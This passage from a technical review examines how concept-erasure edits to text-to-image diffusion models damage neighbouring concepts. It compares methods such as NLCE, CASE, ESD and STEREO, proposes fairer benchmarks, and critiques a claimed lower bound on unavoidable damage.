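| Basketball court, indoor | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Basketball court, outdoor | −13.0 | +0.1 | −15.9 |
| Tennis court, indoor | −6.3 | −1.6 | −15.6 |
| Tennis court, outdoor | −7.2 | −0.4 | −14.6 |
| Rainforest | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The courts lost as much as the football field when the list contained no sports scenes, but very little when it did. The football field disappeared just as thoroughly either way. By the study's own rules, the default list should include all the other scenes, but it protected the courts poorly. Perhaps a long list gives each scene too little weight in training. The test covers only one target and one method, and SPARE doesn't use projections, but a loss of 15 points is large even for a measure as coarse as the CLIP score.

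Predicting which neighbours need protection would help engineers. Benitez Pereira and colleagues made 900 edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three methods on 300 target concepts (100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes). After each edit, they measured the damage to the other 99 concepts in the target's group. They also computed the similarity of each pair of concepts from text, pictures, the network's activations and shared attributes. None of these four measures reliably predicted the damage across methods and groups.

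The concept most similar to the target is still worth protecting. In the best case, SPARE on scenes, it was among the five most damaged concepts for 56 of the 100 targets, compared with about five expected by chance. Benitez Pereira and colleagues disclose that, for people and scenes, they mistakenly started the pictures before and after the edit from different random noise, which accounts for some of the random variation in these results.

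HUB tests damage to neighbours using words chosen by similarity to the target rather than by the method's developers. For each target, it takes the 100 words from the dictionary database WordNet that CLIP rates as most similar, and generates ten pictures of each. The CASE paper uses this test only for nudity. In HUB's original experiments, erasing Pikachu damaged other characters, but it also damaged things that only share his colour, which a list of nine other characters would not have revealed. The unedited model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten pictures, compared with six after UCE, four after MACE, two after ESD and one after Receler. Ten pictures are too few to separate UCE from the unedited model, but the larger drops are clear.

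### Tests on dog breeds and flowers

NLCE, the method of Shi and colleagues, chooses its reference automatically. It searches the titles of Wikipedia articles for names whose text vectors are close to the target's and removes those that are too abstract or too rarely read. From the rest, it selects the ten whose pictures most resemble the target's as the reference. The tests measure accuracy on up to 93 other dog breeds or 33 other flower types, so most of the tested neighbours are not in the reference.

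NLCE edits the keys and values with a combination of projections similar to the one in CASE. In the notation used for CASE, and without the weights that NLCE gives to individual directions, the matrix is

I − βP_F + γP_R P_F,

where β sets how much of the concept NLCE removes and γ how much of its overlap with the reference it puts back. If both are 1, this equals I − (I − P_R)P_F, which is the transpose of CASE's matrix. Two later stages find the parts of the picture where traces of the target remain, weaken the target's influence there and set the affected features to zero.

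In the three-dimensional example, the transpose sends the target u to 0.8v, as SuMa's projection does. It also moves the neighbour v to (0.51, 0.98, 0), a distance of 0.48, but every input keeps its dot product with the original v. NLCE thus preserves the neighbour's readout but moves its vector, whereas CASE does the reverse. Keeping the vector fixed may matter less for the images than the algebra of CASE suggests, although NLCE's later stages may also explain part of its results.

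Shi and colleagues erased two dog breeds and two flowers, one at a time, and NLCE retained more of the other classes than any of nine rival methods. Its lead was large for the Chesapeake Bay Retriever and the camellia, but those targets remained recognisable in 16% and 12% of their pictures. NLCE completely removed the Bluetick and the alpine sea holly, but its lead over the best rival that also did so was less than three percentage points.

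NLCE retained even more when it erased ten breeds at once, with 92% accuracy on the other breeds compared with 79% and 76% after single erasures. With several targets, NLCE first checks whether a prompt mentions one of them or something very similar, and applies only the matching edits. Most prompts for other breeds would then pass through unedited, which probably explains the higher accuracy. Changing γ from 0.8 to 1.2 left the accuracy at exactly 91.90%, as expected if the edit rarely acts on these prompts. The 92% therefore mainly measures how well NLCE detects which prompts to edit.

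The automatic search can also fail. For the dog breed "Chow", it returned names that only sound similar, such as Shou Zi Chew (the head of TikTok), and NLCE did not erase the breed. When Shi and colleagues searched for "Chow (Dog Breed)" instead, they got other dogs.

The classifier also has a weakness, because it assigns every picture to one of the classes it knows. After NLCE erased the alpine sea holly, the pictures still looked much like that flower, but the classifier labelled them as the Mexican aster or another similar flower. A small change in the pictures can therefore count as complete erasure of the target or complete loss of a neighbour.

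Shi and colleagues report a recovery rate of 29.6% for NLCE under Ring-A-Bell, compared with 33.1% for UCE, 13.4% for RECE and 83.1% for the unedited model. They do not give separate rates for the dogs and flowers, their most demanding tests of preservation, so those tests cannot show whether preserving close neighbours leaves the target recoverable.

### What a fair test would include

A fair test needs neighbours that the method does not protect, at a range of distances from the target. The 94 dog breeds would suit this. A researcher could choose one breed to erase, sort the other 93 by similarity to it, divide them into bands and put half of each band in the reference. Repeating the edit with the halves swapped would show how well each breed survives with and without protection. If the two results agree, the edit protects features that the breeds share, rather than only the breeds in the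 reference.

No single measure of similarity predicts damage reliably, so the bands should be based on several, including resemblance between pictures. The test should also include neighbours from other categories that share one feature with the target, such as the banana for Pikachu.

The methods should run at strengths that erase the target equally well, because any method can retain more by erasing less. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tried to do this for people and scenes by adjusting the settings by hand, but the methods still differed considerably. Matching methods on their highest recovery rate across several tests would be stricter than matching them on ordinary prompts. The recovery tests must use the same references as the retention tests to show whether protection itself makes recovery easier. Each recovery rate should appear next to the unedited model's rate, so that targets like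 Buzz Lightyear do not make an edit look more secure than it is.

Researchers could use a classifier that can answer "none of these" as the detector, and have people check a sample of the edited pictures. Pictures from before and after the edit should start from the same random noise.

It would also be better if someone other than the methods' developers ran the test. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that could serve as a basis. It runs twelve erasure methods under common conditions, and other researchers can add methods and measures. So far, its public leaderboard compares the methods only on nudity.

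## Whether overlap makes some loss unavoidable

Better tests can show how much each method damages a target's neighbours, but not whether a better method could avoid the damage. No linear map P can delete the concept and fully preserve the reference if their subspaces share a nonzero direction d, because deleting the concept requires Pd = 0 and preserving the reference requires Pd = d.

A reference subspace can contain the target even if no single neighbour does. In the running example, the target u = (1, 0, 0) and its neighbour v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) share no direction, so SPLINCE can delete u and keep v. A second neighbour, v′ = (0.8, −0.6, 0), is also 37 degrees from the target. Because v + v′ = 1.6u, every linear map that keeps both neighbours also keeps u.

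Some formulas still return an answer in this case, but it is a compromise. Ortho, the method of Canizales and colleagues, is meant to set the target's readout to zero and leave the readouts of v and v′ unchanged. With these three vectors, its pseudoinverse gives x − 0.44(u·x)u. The target's readout on u falls from 1 to 0.56 instead of 0, and the readout of v on itself falls from 1 to 0.72.

If the two subspaces are close but share no direction, they can be separated exactly, though with SPLINCE's 1/sin θ stretching, which is a factor of about 57 at an angle of 1 degree. Subspaces estimated from noisy data rarely share a direction exactly, so in practice separation is more likely to cause extreme stretching than to be impossible.

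This proof doesn't apply to nonlinear edits, because they can treat u differently from v and v′. But a nonlinear edit must still give identical vectors the same output. If a horse prompt and a donkey prompt produced the same vector at some layer, and later layers received only that vector, no edit at that layer could change one picture without changing the other. So it matters how much the vectors of different concepts actually overlap.

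### A lower bound on the damage

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), a benchmark with over 100 concepts, describes damage to other concepts as "concept entanglement". Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, set out to prove that some of this damage is unavoidable. (They are not the group behind AdaVD.)

They model a concept as a region instead of a subspace. The region contains the cross-attention activations, averaged over the positions in the image, that the unedited generator produces for prompts whose pictures show the concept. They take these activations at one layer and one denoising step, and add a margin of radius ρ around them. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target region's volume that also lies in the region of at least one other concept. The bound is

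γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ is the average distance by which the edit moves the activations of prompts about other concepts.
- L comes from a smoothness assumption: moving an activation by a distance x changes the probability that the picture shows a given concept by at most Lx.

The proof also uses a minimum-displacement assumption, that an edit which erases the target moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ. It has three steps:

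1. A prompt that always produced the target before the edit does so with probability at most ε afterwards. By smoothness, its activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L, so Δ is at least that large.
2. A share κ of the target's region also belongs to other concepts. Wang and colleagues assume that at least the same share of prompts about other concepts have activations in this overlap. By minimum displacement, the edit moves each of them by at least Δ.
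3. The average movement over all prompts about other concepts is therefore at least κΔ, which gives the bound.

If κ is greater than zero, no edit can reach both ε = 0 and γ = 0. Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 by comparing hundreds of pairs of prompts in the unedited model. With this estimate and ε = 0.05, erasing a target requires moving its activations by at least 5.5. Six methods they used to erase "horse" moved its activations by about 6 to 16.

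### How they estimated the overlap

Nobody can compute the volume of such a region directly, so Wang and colleagues estimated κ from samples. They put each concept's name into the same 50 prompts, ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on them, and recorded the activations in the middle of the network halfway through denoising. For each target, they started with ten plausible neighbours and kept those whose average activation was close to the target's. Their estimate of κ is the share of the target's samples that lie within a set distance of at least one neighbour's sample. That distance is the median distance between pairs of the target's own samples.

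The estimates were 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog. The number of neighbours does not explain the differences, since castle has six and dog has five. With 50 samples, an estimate near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the order of the four animals is uncertain. The estimate for castle ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers, and it was 0.77 early in denoising. Wang and colleagues rely on the ranking of the targets, which changed much less.

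A bigger problem is that the estimate counts kinds of the target as neighbours. Dog's neighbours are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. Horse's include mare, stallion and foal. Mare alone covers 78% of the horse samples, whereas donkey covers 41%. Removing all dogs from a generator removes its labradors by definition, whatever the network. A high κ therefore partly reflects how many of the neighbours are kinds of the target.

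### The thirteen-method study

Wang and colleagues erased the five targets with thirteen methods and used CLIP to assign each picture one of 65 labels. The next table shows results for some of the methods, averaged over the five targets. Indirect prompts mention typical context, such as a jockey and a racetrack, without naming the target. Neighbour preservation is how often CLIP recognises the neighbours, relative to the unedited model.

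| Method | Target absent, direct prompts | Target drawn, indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 20.9% | 80.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

SEOT adjusts the text vectors each time the model runs, and AdvUnlearn trains the generator against adversarial prompts. STEREO's scores for the individual targets average 98.5%, so the 99.8% is probably a minor mistake. No method averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on preservation. TRUST, which retrains only neurons associated with the target, came closest with 94.2% and 76.4%.

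Both columns are harder to interpret because the labels include labrador and beagle. A labrador drawn in response to "dog" counts as successful erasure, while a model that can no longer draw any dogs gets a preservation score near zero. STEREO's 1.8% for dog may therefore partly reflect what a user who wanted no dogs would have asked for.

The bound predicts more damage for targets with a higher κ, at least from methods that erase thoroughly. The table shows neighbour preservation for each target.

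| Target | Estimated κ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD | SEOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 98.2% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60% | 72.4% | 87.4% | 82.0% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 97.1% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75% | 67.4% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81% | 63.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn, the two methods designed to withstand attacks, match the prediction exactly. ESD and SEOT do not, but they also leave more of the target concept in place, so the minimum damage implied by the bound is smaller for them.

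Wang and colleagues then added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, with κ between 0.37 and 0.83, and erased them with four methods. Average preservation fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. For car alone, it ranged from 16.0% with STEREO to 78.7% with EraseDiff, so the choice of method mattered far more than κ. Among individual targets, only castle (with SEOT and AdvUnlearn) and snake (with ESD) passed both the 90% and 80% marks. These two have the lowest κ, which gives some support for using κ to predict which concepts an engineer can erase cleanly.

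There is less evidence from newer generators. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, ESD preserved 90.9% of cat's neighbours (κ = 0.65), 85.0% of castle's (κ = 0.72) and 77.1% of dog's (κ = 0.92), so preservation fell as κ rose. Dog was also the least thoroughly erased, so stronger erasure does not explain the greater damage to its neighbours. But ESD preserved castle's neighbours about equally well in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though castle's κ was nearly three times as high in SDXL.

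FLUX has no comparable cross-attention layer. A substitute estimate of κ was near 1 even for unrelated concepts such as airplane and teapot, so it does not measure overlap. ESD still damaged neighbours more than unrelated concepts in FLUX, preserving only 36 to 41% of neighbours but at least 95% of unrelated concepts.

### Does the proof hold?

The minimum-displacement assumption comes close to assuming the result. It follows from smoothness for horse prompts but not for donkey prompts. If a prompt produced a horse with probability p before the edit, smoothness requires its activation to move by only (p − ε)/L, so the activation of a donkey prompt that never produced a horse need not move at all. The proof assumes that this activation moves anyway, because it lies in the horse region.

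Smoothness also limits how such an overlap can arise. Two prompts with the same activation must produce an image of a horse with the same probability, and the activation of a donkey prompt that never produces one must be at least 1/L away from that of every prompt that always does. The donkey prompt can therefore enter the horse region only through the margin ρ. Wang and colleagues extend minimum displacement to this margin "by continuity", but a continuous displacement can fall to zero across the margin.

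Their answer is partly empirical. All six methods they used to erase "horse" moved the activations for pony, donkey and deer further than those for castle and car. TRUST, for example, moved the activations for horse by 15.8, those for the neighbouring concepts by 8.8 and those for the unrelated concepts by 3.1. This is good evidence that present methods also affect neighbouring concepts, but it does not show that every possible edit must.

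A more basic problem with the step from volume to prompts is that κ divides the overlap by the size of the target's region, whereas the proof requires the share of prompts about other concepts that fall in the overlap. If the 65 labels are the set of concepts, horse has seven neighbours among the other 64, and γ weights all 64 equally. Even if every prompt about the seven neighbours fell in the overlap, that would be only 11% of the prompts about other concepts, not 81%. Prompts about distant concepts could hardly make up the difference, since Wang and colleagues describe the overlap with such concepts as negligible.

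They state this assumption openly and justify it by supposing that prompts spread evenly over each concept's region, but an even spread isn't enough to justify it. Averaging over the neighbours alone, as their experiments do, would help, but the bound would then depend on how much of the donkey region lies inside the horse region, whereas κ measures how much of the horse region lies inside the donkey region.

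Finally, γ measures movement, which can be harmless. Smoothness limits how much a movement can change a picture but sets no minimum, so a donkey activation can move a long way and still produce a donkey, as the measurements show.

| Target | Method | Average distance neighbours moved | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | ESD | 235.4 | 93.5% |
| Dog | STEREO | 257.0 | 1.8% |
| Castle | ESD | 128.4 | 83.0% |
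| Castle | STEREO | 75.9 | 32.0% |
| Castle | AdvUnlearn | 71.6 | 83.1% |

ESD erased "dog" much less thoroughly than STEREO did, which may explain part of the first contrast. But AdvUnlearn and STEREO both removed "castle" from every picture made with direct prompts, and moved its neighbours about equally far. Wang and colleagues use neighbour preservation as a stand-in for γ, but they also advise engineers to restrict movement to the directions needed for erasure. This makes sense because the direction of a movement matters as well as its length.

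They also check whether STEREO does only the damage that the bound requires. If so, κ(1 − ε)/γ should give the same L for every target, and their values range only from 0.0032 to 0.0035. However, they measured the movement at a later layer than κ. With their estimates of κ for that later layer, such as 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, L ranges from about 0.0015 to 0.0050. The check depends on the actual values of κ, so it isn't enough that the targets rank similarly across layers. STEREO also can't be doing the minimum damage for cat, because AdvUnlearn erased cat more completely while moving its neighbours less than half as far.

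The bound therefore does not prove that robust erasure must ruin images of neighbouring concepts. It predicts qualitatively that targets with more overlap are harder to erase without damaging their neighbours, and the experiments fit this prediction better than the proof gives reason to expect.

### Damage that rises smoothly with similarity

A study of image classifiers found the same tendency but much less damage. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, subtract from each layer's weights W the matrix

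W Σ_T (Σ_T + Σ_R)⁺.

Σ_T is XXᵀ for the layer's inputs X from the target class, and Σ_R is the same product for the other classes. If both matrices have the same main directions, the edit removes a fraction of each direction equal to the target's share of the inputs' total squared length along it. A direction that 100 classes use equally loses 1%, one that only five related classes use equally loses 20%, and one that only the target uses is removed completely.

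Kwon and colleagues derive the formula by strictly requiring that the removed part have no effect on the other classes. When the classes share directions, that requirement can conflict with removing the target completely. The pseudoinverse then produces a compromise, as it does in Ortho.

Researchers tested how erasing one class affects related classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 groups of five related classes. They erased each class in turn from a ResNet-18 network. Accuracy on the other four classes in the group fell by 0.80 percentage points on average, and accuracy outside the group hardly changed. Within groups, the loss of accuracy rose smoothly with the similarity between the classes' average inputs.

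An average loss of 0.80 points is much smaller than the losses in image generators, but the task is also easier. The classifier only has to stop choosing one label, which it was already trained to separate from the others. The experiment did not test whether anyone could recover the erased class from the network's internal vectors. It also used only one method, so the smooth rise shows how that method behaves but does not establish the least damage possible.

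### A limit of geometry or of present methods

A geometric limit would apply to every possible edit of a model, so comparing existing methods can't establish one. The comparison can show, however, that some methods have not reached such a limit. For example, when the concept to be removed was cat, AdvUnlearn erased it more completely than STEREO, leaked less under indirect prompts (0% compared with 7%) and preserved other concepts far better.

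Two other results also suggest that earlier methods did avoidable damage. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob together, CARE erased SpongeBob better than AdaVD did (CLIP score 18.4 vs. 20.3) and changed pictures of dogs less (FID 2.27 vs. 2.79), though it erased Mickey less well. The manifold step of MANCE, which Avitan and colleagues designed to be added to other erasure methods, also reduced leakage within the same budget.

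Some limits apply regardless of the method. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information can remain after an edit removes every trace of a concept. If the edited vector contains no information about a concept Z, it can contain at most H(Y|Z) bits about another feature Y, where H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known.

If half of He and colleagues' chest X-rays showed a tube, then at the rates they found (88% collapsed lungs with a tube, 11% without), a perfect record of which images showed a collapsed lung would contain about 1 bit per image. Perfectly erasing the tube would leave at most 0.51 bits of that. This limit comes from the correlation in the data, so no choice of projection can change it. However, it applies to making the representation completely independent of the tube, which is a stricter requirement than stopping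 an image generator from drawing horses.

For image generators, the most informative comparison would be with a model trained from the start without horse pictures. If that model draws donkeys well and adversarial prompts cannot make it draw a horse, a network can keep donkeys without horses, however much the two concepts overlap in the original model. If adversarial prompts still produce horses, the features of other animals are probably enough to build one, and some leakage is unavoidable if those animals are kept. The comparison would not show whether an edit can turn the original model into the retrained one.

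To test that, researchers could give an edit the best chance of success by training it on the same neighbours they later test, letting it change every layer, and including strong attacks during training. They would then increase the number of weights it may change while holding the recovery rate fixed. If preservation kept improving, the methods would explain the earlier losses. If it levelled off well below the unedited model, and at a lower level for targets with more overlap, a geometric limit would be the better explanation. If the target is horse, the neighbours should be concepts like donkey and zebra rather than mare and foal, because mares and foals are horses and any edit that removes every horse must remove them too.
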